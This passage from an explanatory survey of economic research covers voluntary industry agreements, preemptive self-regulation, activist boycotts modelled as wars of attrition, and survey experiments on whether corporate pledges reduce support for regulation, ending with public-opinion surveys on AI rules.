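A firm can also regulate itself before it bargains. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, preemption benefits the public, but there is no regulator who can offer the firm a deal. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, add such a regulator and find that the firm's early self-regulation can then harm the public.

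The game starts with the firm choosing how much pollution to cut on its own. The regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement. If the talks fail, the regulator asks the legislature for the ideal law and decides how much effort to put into arguing for it, for example by gathering evidence that the pollution does harm and that the industry can afford to stop it. More effort makes the law more likely to pass.

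The more the firm has already cut its pollution, the less a law would add, so the regulator puts less effort into getting one and the law is less likely to pass. The consequences depend on whether the regulator can negotiate.

If legislation is the regulator's only option, the public gains from the firm's voluntary abatement. The law is less likely to pass, but the public keeps that abatement if the bill fails. The regulator could still make the same effort to pass the law, but chooses to make less because the problem is less serious. The firm always abates somewhat in this case, since the first bit of abatement costs almost nothing and makes the law less likely.

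If the regulator can negotiate, the two sides always reach an agreement, because it gives both of them certainty and saves the cost of legislating. The firm's early abatement then matters only through its effect on the bargain, so the firm will abate early only if doing so lowers the agreed target. Any early abatement in this case therefore makes the public worse off.

Suppose, for example, that each unit of abatement is worth 20 to society, that q units cost the firm q², and that giving the law a probability p of passing costs the regulator 100p². The ideal law requires 10 units and brings a net benefit of 100. If the firm has done nothing, the regulator works hard enough to give the law a 50% chance. If legislation is the only option, the firm does best by abating about 3.6 units first, which reduces the chance of a law to 21%.

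| What the regulator can do | Net benefit to society if the firm does nothing first | Net benefit if the firm acts first in its own interest |
|---|---|---|
| Legislate only | 25 | 63 |
| Negotiate, with all the bargaining power | 91 | 80 |
| Negotiate, with no bargaining power | 25 | 25 (the firm chooses to do nothing) |

A regulator with strong bargaining power would get 7.1 units of abatement from a firm that had done nothing, but only about 5.5 from one that had already abated 3.6. If the regulator has no bargaining power, the firm gains nothing by abating early because it can already set the terms.

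The bottom row also shows how the option to negotiate can hurt the public. A regulator with no bargaining power achieves 25 by negotiating but would achieve 63 if it could only legislate, because the firm would then restrain itself. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that banning voluntary agreements would help where regulators are weak bargainers and do harm where they are strong. The ban would have to be binding in advance, because a regulator that reaches the negotiating stage never does worse by making a deal.

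These results still hold if the firm can lobby against the bill, but they depend on how the regulator influences the legislature. If the regulator's effort affects only how strict the law is and not whether it passes, self-regulation neither helps nor harms the public. The results also depend on the order of events. Lyon and Maxwell found that preemptive restraint raises welfare even when a voluntary programme is available, but in their model the programme comes after the attempt to legislate and so does not replace it.

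### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Most of these models assume that the firm does what it has agreed to do. In practice, according to Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, voluntary agreements were not legally binding except in a few cases in the Netherlands and Belgium. A regulator who finds that a firm has broken its promise can only go back to the legislature, and the punishment comes late. In Glachant's model the firm complies only if

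C(B) ≤ δ × [C(L) + x(L)]

C(B) is the cost of the agreed abatement, C(L) is the cost of complying with the law that would follow a breach, and x(L) is what the firm would spend lobbying over that law. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to future costs.

In the earlier pollution example, where a fight would cost the industry 46, the industry would offer up to 6.8 units if it could bind itself. It would keep a promise of up to 6.4 units with a discount factor of 0.9, but only up to 4.8 with a factor of 0.5. Below a factor of about 0.78, it would keep only promises smaller than the 6 units that the law would require.

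An impatient firm will still sign a stricter agreement, because it would rather break the agreement later than face the law now. A signature is therefore poor evidence that a firm means to comply, and some firms will sign only to gain time.

If firms can easily weaken a bill by lobbying, a voluntary agreement looks better by comparison, but the weakened law is also a milder punishment for breaking the agreement. The published version of *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant, 2007) finds that agreements without legal force can do better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the firm nor the regulator discounts the future heavily.

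Governments can strengthen the punishment by settling it in advance. *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson and Wu, 2003) models a policy for farm pollution in which farmers first try to meet a stated environmental goal voluntarily and are taxed if they miss it. It shows that this threat can produce the ideal result. Bryden's (2012) review of real agreements found that some of the most effective were the least voluntary, with substantial penalties for staying out or failing to comply.

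### Restraint that invites a law

In these models, everyone knows what abatement costs, but real regulators often do not. If a firm abates voluntarily and stays profitable, they may conclude that the whole industry could afford a mandate.

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, shows that some firms would welcome a mandate. In his model, one of two competing firms can use a clean technology more cheaply than the other. The government does not know whether the technology is cheap, and would not require it without better information. The more efficient firm can adopt the technology early, at a loss, to show that it is cheap. If the government responds with a mandate, the firm's costs rise, but its rival's rise more.

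The efficient firm gains from the mandate whether the technology is cheap or expensive, so the government has no reason to believe the firm when it says the technology is cheap. Adopting the technology early is more convincing because it costs the firm more when the technology is expensive.

One of Denicolò's numerical examples shows when the government can trust the signal. If the technology is expensive, adopting it early cuts the efficient firm's profit by 44% until the government acts, and a mandate then raises its profit to 27% above the original level. Pretending the technology is cheap is profitable only if the period after the mandate counts more than about 1.65 times as much as the period before it. If it does, firms will sometimes bluff, and the government may impose a mandate that costs more than it is worth.

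For this kind of signalling to occur, the mandate must benefit the firm that restrains itself and be good policy only when compliance costs are low. The government must be too pessimistic about those costs to act without the signal, and the firm must care enough about future profits. Denicolò accepts that these conditions are restrictive and offers signalling as an addition to the theory of preemption.

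He suggests the oil company Arco as an example. Arco developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California to base its new fuel standards on it, which a firm trying to prevent a mandate would not have done. California adopted the rules in 1992, with Arco's support and over strong opposition from the industry association.

A low-cost voluntary standard is an attractive way for a firm to prevent a mandate. But by revealing how little compliance costs, adopting one could weaken the industry's best argument against a law, that compliance would be too expensive. Maxwell and colleagues' model leaves out this risk because its players already know the costs.

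### Judging an agreement

An industry can meet its target even if the agreement had no effect, because firms might have done the same anyway. Judging an agreement therefore requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Böhringer, who used such estimates to study voluntary agreements, concluded that monitoring is not enough and that effective agreements need more demanding goals, which governments must negotiate intensively.

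A voluntary agreement that improves on business as usual may still be worse than the law it displaced. Judging that requires knowing how likely the law was, what it would have required after lobbying, and how much more it would have cost. In the bargaining example with a 50% chance of a mandate, the legislature would deliver 40 units on average. Society does just as well under an agreement for 20 units because they are cheaper and certain, although an observer who counted only pollution would call the agreement a failure.

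The comparison must also start before the firm's early abatement. In the example based on Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm that has already abated 3.6 units agrees to about 5.5. This is more than it was doing before the talks, and more than the 4.9 units the regulator could then expect on average from going to the legislature. Both comparisons favour the agreement, but they leave out the 1.6 units the public lost when the firm's early abatement weakened the regulator's position.

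The regulator's approval is good evidence only if the regulator was trying to serve the public. Most of these models assume that it was, but Hansen (1997) drops the assumption and finds that a regulator and an industry may then make agreements that raise compliance costs and reduce social welfare. An effective legislative veto makes such agreements less likely but does not rule them out.

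## Activist pressure and the timing of concessions

People who distrust a regulator, or who cannot get a law passed, can put pressure on a firm directly. In 2000 Greenpeace objected to Coca-Cola's use of hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate, in its drinks dispensers. It called a boycott instead of asking governments to ban the gases. The boycott began shortly before the Sydney Olympics, which Coca-Cola was sponsoring, and Greenpeace offered the public a poster of the company's polar bears on a melting ice cap. Coca-Cola announced that it would stop using the gases by the 2004 Games.

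*Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) uses this case to explain private politics, a term Baron coined. He suspects that most boycotts fail and that people remember the ones that worked. But a count of campaigns would miss the firms that changed their conduct to avoid being targeted, just as a count of presidential vetoes misses the bills that Congress softened to avoid a veto.

### Conceding before the campaign

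Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, describe a campaign as a demand, a reward for meeting it and a threat of harm for refusing. The firm gives in if its profit under the new practice, plus the reward, is at least its current profit minus the harm. Some firms never respond to such offers, and the activist does not know whether it is facing one.

Suppose each unit of better practice costs the firm 1, and the activist's best campaign is to threaten harm of 6 and offer a reward worth 2. The activist can then demand 8 units. If there is an even chance that the firm will refuse whatever happens, Baron and Diermeier's formulas imply that the activist would accept 2 units in advance instead of campaigning. The activist accepts less because the campaign may fail and will cost it something either way. The firm would concede up to 6 units to avoid the harm, so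 both sides prefer the early concession.

But after the firm moves 2 units, the activist may return and treat the new practice as the starting point. In this example, the activist would then demand 10. A firm that foresees this will offer nothing, unless the activist has a reputation for leaving cooperative firms alone or the concession sends the activist to a rival instead.

BP's early concession both deflected and attracted activist pressure. In 1997 BP became the first large oil company to support policies to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and when Greenpeace and other groups launched a boycott over climate change in 2001, they targeted Exxon Mobil instead. But a Greenpeace campaigner also told the Wall Street Journal that BP's green image had given the group a reason to push the company to live up to it. An activist shareholder resolution at BP on phasing out oil and gas won 7% of the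 vote. In 2002 BP left the group lobbying to open an Alaskan wildlife refuge to drilling.

An online experiment by Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, gives some support to the idea that threats produce early offers. Participants played the roles of two internet companies, a cooperative activist and a confrontational activist. The cooperative activist could endorse only one company's privacy policy, and the other company became the target of a hacking campaign. The more harm the confrontational activist threatened, the more privacy protection the companies offered in return for the endorsement. Both activists favoured the company that already had a basic privacy policy, even though it offered less. This counts against the fear that good conduct only leads activists to demand more, but the participants were playing roles in a game where exactly one company was always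 targeted.

*Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron, 2014) presents a theory in which even an activist that wants a great deal may moderate its demand to get more restraint from the firm before a campaign begins. If the firm would fight an extreme demand, a campaign for it would be expensive and likely to fail, so a small gesture might be enough to deter it. A moderate demand that the firm would probably meet makes a campaign more attractive to the activist, so the firm must offer more to prevent it. The tactic is risky because the firm may decide that the necessary offer costs too much and let the campaign happen.

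Baron's theory also includes a legislature. Some practices are safe from legislation because no bill to change them could pass. A firm worried only about legislation changes its practices just enough to be safe, but an activist can push it further. The firm can also lobby to reduce the amount of restraint it needs. If the activist draws voters' attention to the issue in the districts of decisive legislators, lobbying becomes more expensive, so the firm lobbies less and restrains itself more. In the static deterrence model of Maxwell and colleagues, by contrast, restraint makes firms lobby harder.

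Firms usually have to decide how much to self-regulate before they know whether activists will target them. According to Baron (2016), in *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism*, this gives activists influence over many more firms than they could fight. A firm that wants to prevent a campaign must do enough to satisfy an activist who had already targeted it, even if the chance of being targeted is small. The least vulnerable firms ignore the threat. Some of the most vulnerable also choose not to prevent a campaign, because one against them is so promising to activists that preventing it would be too expensive. These firms may still improve their conduct a little to make a campaign less likely to succeed.

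A good record can help a company even when it fails to prevent a campaign, as in the case of Anheuser-Busch. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer with a boycott unless it gave black-owned businesses a share of its purchases equal to black Americans' share of its sales. The company already bought $18 million of goods from minority suppliers and had good relations with black leaders in its home city. It publicised its record wherever Jackson appeared, and after a year he withdrew his criticism.

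### The firm and the regulator

These models concern how much a firm concedes, while Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, study how long it waits before conceding. In their model, restraint is all or nothing. At any moment the firm can adopt it voluntarily or a regulator can impose it, and either step is final. Both the firm and the regulator prefer voluntary restraint to public regulation, which brings extra costs, but the firm would most like to do nothing.

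| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Yearly rate at which everyone discounts the future | 0.05 |
| s | Regulator's yearly benefit from the restraint | 3 |
| q | Regulator's extra yearly cost if it has to impose and monitor the restraint | 1 |
| c | Firm's yearly cost of the restraint | 2 |
| k | Firm's extra yearly cost under public regulation, such as paperwork | 1 |

Neither side can have a predictable plan. If the firm were about to restrain itself, the regulator would wait and save q. But if the regulator were sure to wait, the firm would never act. The only equilibrium is one in which both act at random times, at these yearly rates:

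Firm self-regulates: r(s − q)/q

Regulator acts: rc/k

Each side moves at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between acting now and waiting. The regulator gets s − q = 2 a year forever if it acts now, or 3 a year if it waits, but only after the firm moves. With that delay, the two options are worth the same if the firm moves at a rate of 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance in any year. The firm pays 2 a year if it acts now, or 3 a year once the regulator acts. These are equally bad if the regulator also moves at a rate of 0.1. With both rates at 0.1, the expected delay is 1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 5 years, and the two sides are equally likely to move first.

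In this model, a regulator with higher costs is more likely to end up regulating.

| Regulator's extra cost q | Firm's rate | Regulator's rate | Expected delay | Chance that regulation is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2.9 years | 29% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 years | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 6.7 years | 67% |
| 2.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.1 years | 91% |
| Above 3 | 0 | 0 | No restraint | None |

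A regulator that finds action costly is willing to wait even if the firm is in no hurry, so the firm concedes more slowly. The regulator's rate stays the same because it depends only on the firm's costs, so the regulator moves first more often. In the last row, q exceeds s, which means regulating would cost more than it is worth. The firm does nothing because it no longer faces a threat of regulation.

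If the firm's cost k rises from 1 to 2, the regulator can act at half the rate and still keep the firm willing to concede. The expected delay is again 6.7 years, but the chance of public regulation falls to one in three.

### The boycott as a war of attrition

Next, Egorov and Harstad replace the regulator with an activist who cannot impose anything but can start a boycott. The activist gains b a year if the firm adopts the restraint, which may reflect concern for others, as it would for AI welfare campaigners. While the boycott lasts, the activist loses e a year and the firm loses h a year, where h is greater than c. If the activist ends the boycott, the firm recovers g, the yearly equivalent of part of the reputational damage it suffered when the boycott began.

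Each side hopes that the other will give up first, which economists call a war of attrition. In the equilibrium that Egorov and Harstad emphasise, the yearly rates are:

Firm gives in: re/b

Activist gives up: r(h − c)/(g + c)

Suppose b = 4, e = 8, h = 10 and g = 2, with r and c as before. The firm gives in and the activist gives up at the same rate, 0.1 per year, so the boycott lasts five years on average and succeeds half the time. If the activist cares twice as much about the issue, so that b = 8, the firm gives in at half the previous rate. The boycott then lasts 6.7 years on average and succeeds one time in three. An activist that cares more will continue with a lower chance of success, so the firm can hold out longer. Egorov and Harstad attribute this to the activist's inability to commit to a long boycott from the start.

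Their two examples of boycotts that succeeded without government intervention do not fit the model equally well. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, an outdated oil storage facility, in the North Sea. Greenpeace activists occupied it on 30 April, accompanied by journalists. By June, sales at Shell's German petrol stations were down 20% to 30%, and as much as 40% in some areas. Shell gave in on 20 June.

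In Egorov and Harstad's model, when both sides give up at random times, a larger yearly loss to the firm makes a boycott less likely to succeed, because the activist gives up faster while the firm's rate of giving in does not change. Brent Spar looks more like a firm surrendering because the boycott hurt. It better fits another equilibrium, in which the firm gives in at once because it expects the activist never to stop. In a third equilibrium, the activist stops at once. Egorov and Harstad concentrate on the equilibrium with random timing because it is the only one in which a boycott lasts long enough to observe.

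From 2000 to 2004, the Rainforest Action Network campaigned against Citigroup for lending to companies engaged in unsustainable mining and logging. Students cut up their Citibank cards, and protesters picketed executives' homes. The activists were almost ready to give up when the bank's links to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, damaged its reputation. Citigroup eventually joined three other banks in establishing the Equator Principles, a set of standards for the projects they finance. A decade later, 80 banks in 34 countries followed them, Baron and colleagues report.

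Egorov and Harstad interpret the Enron scandal as an increase in g, since Citigroup had more to gain from repairing its reputation. In their model, g affects only the rate at which the activists quit, so the scandal helped the campaign by making them less likely to quit, but did not make the bank readier to concede. A simpler explanation is that the scandal made Citigroup more eager to settle.

In the model's equilibrium with random timing, a boycott that has begun is worth nothing to the activist on average, because stopping immediately would be just as good. The activist therefore starts one only if the launch itself brings a benefit, such as publicity or new members. Firms whose reputations would suffer most at the launch are more likely to concede before a boycott begins, which fits the common observation that companies with famous brands do more to appear responsible.

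### All three together

When a regulator is also present, a boycott brings regulation sooner but does not make the firm concede faster. Egorov and Harstad assume that the regulator does not care whether a boycott is going on, so the firm must concede at the same rate with or without one to keep the regulator waiting. But the activist will pay for a boycott only if it is likely to bring restraint sooner, so the regulator must be quicker to act during a boycott.

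The earlier numbers illustrate how large the effect can be if we also assume that starting the boycott costs the activist a one-off 4, or 0.2 a year.

| Stage | Rate at which the firm concedes | Rate at which the regulator acts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the boycott | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| During the boycott | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| After the activist gives up | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The activist also gives up faster, at a rate of 0.5 a year, because otherwise the threat of regulation on top of the boycott would make the firm concede at once. The average boycott now lasts ten months instead of five years. Half of the boycotts end in public regulation, about 42% end when the activist gives up, and only 8% end when the firm concedes.

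Activist groups in several countries boycotted Nestlé in the 1980s and 1990s over its marketing of infant formula to mothers. According to Egorov and Harstad, years of boycotts produced no credible voluntary action, but governments intervened. In 2003, for example, India effectively banned Nestlé's promotion of breast-milk substitutes and feeding bottles.

The case only weakly supports this particular mechanism. A campaign may inform officials about a harm or anger voters, and either could lead to regulation. Egorov and Harstad deliberately leave out these obvious links to show that boycotts could bring on regulation even without them. Their result also depends on which equilibrium the players reach. In another equilibrium, the regulator stays out during the boycott and the firm concedes at a rate of 0.7. That equals the combined rate of the firm and the regulator in the table, so the activist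 gets restraint just as quickly, but from the firm.

### Who benefits from the option to self-regulate

If the firm had no credible way to restrain itself, a regulator with q below s would have no reason to wait and would act immediately. In the example, the firm would pay 3 a year forever, a total cost of 60 at a 5% discount rate. With the option to self-regulate, its expected cost is 40. The regulator's expected benefit is 40 in both cases, because the loss from delay equals what it hoped to save by waiting. The activist's expected benefit falls from 80 under immediate regulation to 64 when the firm can self-regulate.

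The firm therefore gets all the gain from the option, and the people who want restraint are worse off. Consumers in Maxwell and colleagues' model avoid a political fight in return, but the activist has no such benefit because the regulator would have acted anyway.

Egorov and Harstad find the opposite when there is no regulator. A boycott is useful only if the firm can give in, so the option to self-regulate helps activists and exposes the firm to pressure. A firm should therefore want to make its promises binding if it faces a regulator, but may prefer to be unable to do so if it faces only activists.

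Activists are less certain to benefit in this case than to be harmed in the other. In the equilibrium with random timing, the boycott's cost cancels out the activist's expected gain. People who care about the issue but don't contribute to the boycott still gain, and the activist gains if the firm concedes immediately.

Self-regulation and activism are more common in the United States, and public regulation is more common in Europe. Egorov and Harstad (2017) point out that this pattern fits their model, in which a more active regulator makes boycotts rarer and shorter. But many other differences between the United States and Europe could also produce it.

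### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that after a concession the firm cannot abandon its restraint and the activist cannot return with a new demand, as some activists did with BP. If the regulator expected some backsliding, so that voluntary restraint was worth only 2.5 a year to it instead of 3, the firm would have to concede at twice the rate to keep the regulator waiting, all else equal. If voluntary restraint were worth less than 2, the regulator would act immediately. The model also leaves out voluntary standards that are weaker than the law would be, but the same calculation applies to them.

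It also assumes that the activist values public regulation as highly as self-regulation. Egorov and Harstad's example of a government acting before any campaign is San Francisco's 2010 vote to stop restaurants giving away toys with unhealthy children's meals. But McDonald's got around the rule by charging ten cents for the toy.

The random timing is harder to take literally, since executives do not choose at random when to act. Economists usually defend such equilibria on the grounds that each side is slightly unsure of the other's costs, so its decisions look random from outside. Even so, constant rates imply that a boycott in its fifth year is as likely to end within a month as one that has just begun. In practice, public interest may fade, and events such as the Enron scandal may intervene. The odd results about costly regulators and committed activists arise because each side is exactly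 indifferent between acting and waiting. Testing them would require data on the length and outcome of many boycotts, including failures that few people remember.

*Radical Activism and Self-regulation* (Chiroleu-Assouline and Lambert-Mogiliansky, 2022) drops the further assumption that all players know one another's costs and benefits. Its activist can disrupt only a few firms and does not know how much disruption would hurt each one. The activist's best strategy is to make the firms compete for a guarantee that it will leave them alone, which it gives to those that concede enough. It attacks the firms that pollute most and are least vulnerable, because more vulnerable firms will concede more to get the guarantee.

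This differs from Baron's 2016 theory, in which activists cannot promise to stay away and prefer vulnerable targets. Baron cites several empirical studies that found activists choosing such targets. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lambert-Mogiliansky's theory may therefore be a better description of what a well-organised activist should do than of what most activists do.

Information can also be an activist's main source of leverage. *Informing Markets vs. Regulators* (Egorov and Harstad 2019) models activists who discover that a product is harmful and can tell either its buyers or the regulator. They tell buyers when the industry is very competitive, and the regulator when most of the industry's products are likely to be quite harmful. The prospect of a boycott motivates more self-regulation than the prospect of lobbying, but only in very competitive markets. In such a market, a regulator may therefore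 get more self-regulation by committing to ignore activists.

Activist pressure can complement regulation. Wiseman and a co-author (2012) modelled a government that sets a quality standard but cannot enforce it effectively. The threat of a lawsuit or a campaign can then discipline firms that might otherwise ignore the standard. Daubanes and Rochet (2013), in *Activists versus Captured Regulators*, find that activists may improve social welfare when the industry has captured its regulator, even though they know less than the regulator and their actions are wasteful. Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014), in *Private Politics and Public Interest*, expect campaigns to do the most good when the harm is serious, the firm cares intensely about its reputation and the activist is not too passionate.

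More activist groups can mean less pressure on a firm. In an extension of their model, Egorov and Harstad consider several identical groups, any of which can make the firm surrender immediately by starting a boycott. Each group would rather leave that burden to another, so the firm concedes more slowly than it would to a single group. Groups with different methods may avoid this problem. In the experiment by Baron and colleagues, participants playing donors moved money from the cooperative activist to the confrontational one, whose threats led companies to offer the cooperative activist more.

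## Whether voluntary standards weaken demand for law

The models of preemption assume that people become less eager for a law when they see firms restrain themselves. Researchers have tested this by describing voluntary steps to people and asking whether they still want the government to act, with conflicting results.

### An experiment with voters, activists and officials

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, surveyed voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental rules. The voters were 1,708 American adults. The activists were 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed an online petition about climate change. The officials were 923 politicians, administrators and staff from all levels of government, and another 608 took part in a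 second survey a year later.

Participants first read arguments for and against a strict measure and said whether the government should adopt it. Five of the six measures were bans on bluefin tuna sales, genetically modified food, plastic food and drink containers, wind turbines where birds might be at risk, and neonics, a type of insecticide that may kill bees. The sixth would have required all new cars to reach 60 miles per gallon by 2020.

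The researchers then asked participants to suppose that companies had voluntarily done something milder. They varied whether all the companies or only half joined the programme (its breadth) and how far the companies went (its depth). In the plastics case, for example, companies promised containers with either 70% or 30% recycled content. Participants said whether they still wanted the law, then answered again for a programme of the same depth but different breadth.

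The table gives the change in support for the law, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant considered three issues, and the ranges cover the separate results for the first, second and third issues.

| Group | All firms, deep | All firms, shallow | Half the firms, deep | Half the firms, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | −21 to −20 | −16 to −13 | −3 to −2 | −3 to −1 |
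| Petition signers | −19 to −17 | −13 to −10 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| Officials (first survey) | −12 to −11 | −10 to −7 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

Voters also reacted more strongly when the whole industry took part, but the depth of the programme made no difference to them. Only the activists clearly distinguished deep programmes from shallow ones, and even for them a shallow programme had 60% to 70% of the effect of a deep one. This counts against the model of Maxwell and colleagues, in which people respond to how much of the problem remains. It is consistent with the concern that people who have not organised are poor judges of what firms offer them.

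Malhotra (2019) described simulations based on these results, in which supporters of a law won 68% of the time without self-regulation. That figure fell to 4% if the whole industry adopted deep restraints and to 16% if it adopted shallow ones. Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective."

The second survey of officials tested finer differences in how many companies joined. Support for a law fell by 4 or 5 points when 75% of companies joined, by 7 to 11 points when 95% joined, and by 12 to 16 when all did. On average, the last 5% of companies accounted for more than a third of the effect, so industries that cannot stop free riding would lose much of it.

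The gap between full and partial participation is partly a product of the survey's design, because people who had just imagined a whole industry acting were unimpressed when only half did. Looking only at the first programme each Audubon affiliate considered for an issue, Malhotra and colleagues found that half the industry's participation reduced support by 4 to 6 points. For officials, the cleanest comparison uses only the first programme on the first issue, where full participation reduced support by 9 points and half participation by 4. An earlier draft by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined. These figures better support the published article's weaker claim that the effect was strongest when all companies joined.

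Another possible problem is that asking people the same question twice prompts them to change their answer. In 2018 the researchers repeated the tuna and neonics experiments with about 2,000 people each and asked some of them only once. The effects were about the same.

### Solution or admission

In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) found instead that announcing a change in corporate practice could increase support for a law requiring it. Their two studies covered practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. The effect depended on people's politics.

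The American Bar Foundation's project description, *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, uses McDonald's as an example. If the company stops selling eggs from caged hens, its customers may decide that a ban on cages is unnecessary because business is dealing with the problem. Or they may take the change as an admission that cages are wrong and become more willing to support a ban. A voluntary change can also reveal information about a company's costs, as in Denicolò's signalling model.

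Both readings appeared in a later study, *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023), where ESG stands for environmental, social and governance. Its two experiments, with more than 2,800 people in total, used real company statements instead of imagined programmes.

In the first experiment, reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no statistically significant effect on support for bills that would require a refundable deposit on bottles. Kim and colleagues also told some participants that the company supported a bill, and others that it opposed one. The pledges improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility but did not make its position on the bill more persuasive.

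The researchers chose neonics for the second experiment because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect there. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to protect bees, along with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Their support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher than that of people who had not read the material, and about 5 points higher than their own support before reading it.

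Participants who had read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, a belief associated with more support for regulation. They also thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support. The small net effect may therefore combine two larger effects that nearly cancel out. But the researchers did not vary these beliefs directly, so the beliefs may not have caused the changes in support.

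Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test in which a whole industry acts and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, which was only marginally significant.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 replication by Malhotra and colleagues, which found a substantial fall on the same issue. The results may differ because people had become used to corporate pledges. Kim and colleagues were concerned enough about this to ask participants whether they already believed companies were making such efforts. Those who did would have learned little from the experiment.

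### Why the results differ

The studies asked about different actions and different laws.

| Study | Voluntary action | Law | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malhotra and colleagues | All or half of an industry takes a milder step | Mostly bans | Large fall if all firms join |
| Dana and Nadler | Announced changes in corporate practice | A requirement to follow the same practice | Can rise, depending on politics |
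| Kim and colleagues, first experiment | Coca-Cola's plastic pledges | Bottle deposits | No significant change |
| Kim and colleagues, second experiment | Walmart's efforts on neonics | Two bans and a labelling rule | Small rise |

How much of the industry takes part probably explains some of the disagreement. If only one company acts, most of the problem remains and a law is still the obvious way to bind its competitors, so a law has more to add than it would if the whole industry acted. But this cannot explain why Kim and colleagues found almost no effect even when the whole industry took part.

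The strictness of the law may matter as much. Someone who hears that every food company will label genetically modified ingredients might stop wanting a ban on them but welcome compulsory labelling. Malhotra and colleagues would count this as a fall in support for regulation, while a survey about compulsory labelling might show a rise. If this is right, voluntary standards shift support from severe laws to laws that make the standards binding. A firm facing a serious threat of a ban would benefit, but a firm facing only a mild law might make that law more likely. The Walmart experiment fits this explanation poorly, since two of its three measures were bans and overall support still rose slightly.

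How much people had already thought about the issue could also affect the result. An announcement about an obscure problem makes many people aware of it. *Selfish Corporations*, a study of support for corporate bailouts, found that attempts to improve big business's image could backfire because they drew attention to a subject the public already viewed negatively. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the survey covered 6,727 Americans during the coronavirus pandemic. It did not test voluntary standards, but a company that advertises its restraint may run the same risk.

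Politics may influence whether people see a voluntary standard as solving a problem or admitting to one. Kim and colleagues report that the increase in support for regulation found in earlier research was concentrated among conservatives. Perhaps people who usually distrust regulation are reassured when a company accepts the practice that a law would require. People who already favour the law have less room to increase their support and more reason to ask whether the law is still needed.

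For voluntary standards to weaken demand for law substantially, people also have to believe that firms will keep their promises. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) surveyed 1,564 people in Switzerland, which was holding a referendum on the conduct of Swiss firms in other countries. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Self-regulation reduced that support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially. Malhotra and colleagues had removed most of the doubt about whether companies would keep their promises by asking participants to suppose that they acted as described, so their results may overstate the effect of a promise alone.

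### From opinions to laws

Even a reliable change in survey answers may not change a law. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether people will take on the burden of campaigning, which none of these surveys measured. Someone whose support drops by 10 points may never have intended to campaign, or may be a committed organiser who carries on anyway. The activists surveyed by Malhotra and colleagues are the most informative group here because many had already given money or signed a petition, but they too were only stating opinions.

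The surveys of officials are weaker evidence than they first appear. About 9% of those invited completed the first survey and 6% the second, and at least three quarters of the respondents worked in local government, which does not set national fuel standards. At work, officials would also hear from lobbyists, and from campaigners who call the voluntary programme inadequate. The surveys recorded reactions within minutes, but passing a law can take years. In that time, firms may break their promises or a scandal may revive interest in regulation.

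Some evidence comes from the behaviour of actual officials. Innes and Sam found lighter enforcement for companies in the 33/50 programme, which suggests that regulators do respond to voluntary action, though only in how they apply existing rules. The closing of GAO's recommendation on derivatives is more relevant to the demand for law, but it is a single case.

Another study came closer to real political behaviour. Shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023) offered some people in a representative sample of 2,051 the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund. The final version, *Green Investing and Political Behavior (2026)*, reports that the offer did not reduce political donations or intentions to vote for the law. A repeat in the United Kingdom found similar results, and if anything the offer slightly increased support. However, the experiment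 tests whether people lose interest in a law when they can act privately, not when firms restrain themselves.

Surveys about AI have mostly measured which kind of regulation people prefer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to judge possible AI rules with varied features. On average they preferred government authority to private authority, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that American voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. This suggests that voluntary standards start with less public support than binding rules in the United States. Neither survey shows whether demand for a law would fall if companies adopted such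 standards, because neither compared people who knew of voluntary action with people who did not.

The same institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, found that support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards instead of one with no AI-specific rules. A less strict option can evidently reduce support for a ban, but the safeguards in this case were mandatory. Voluntary safeguards might have a smaller effect because many Americans distrust the industry's motives. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, 43% thought that AI companies' own proposals for regulation were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and a third were unsure.

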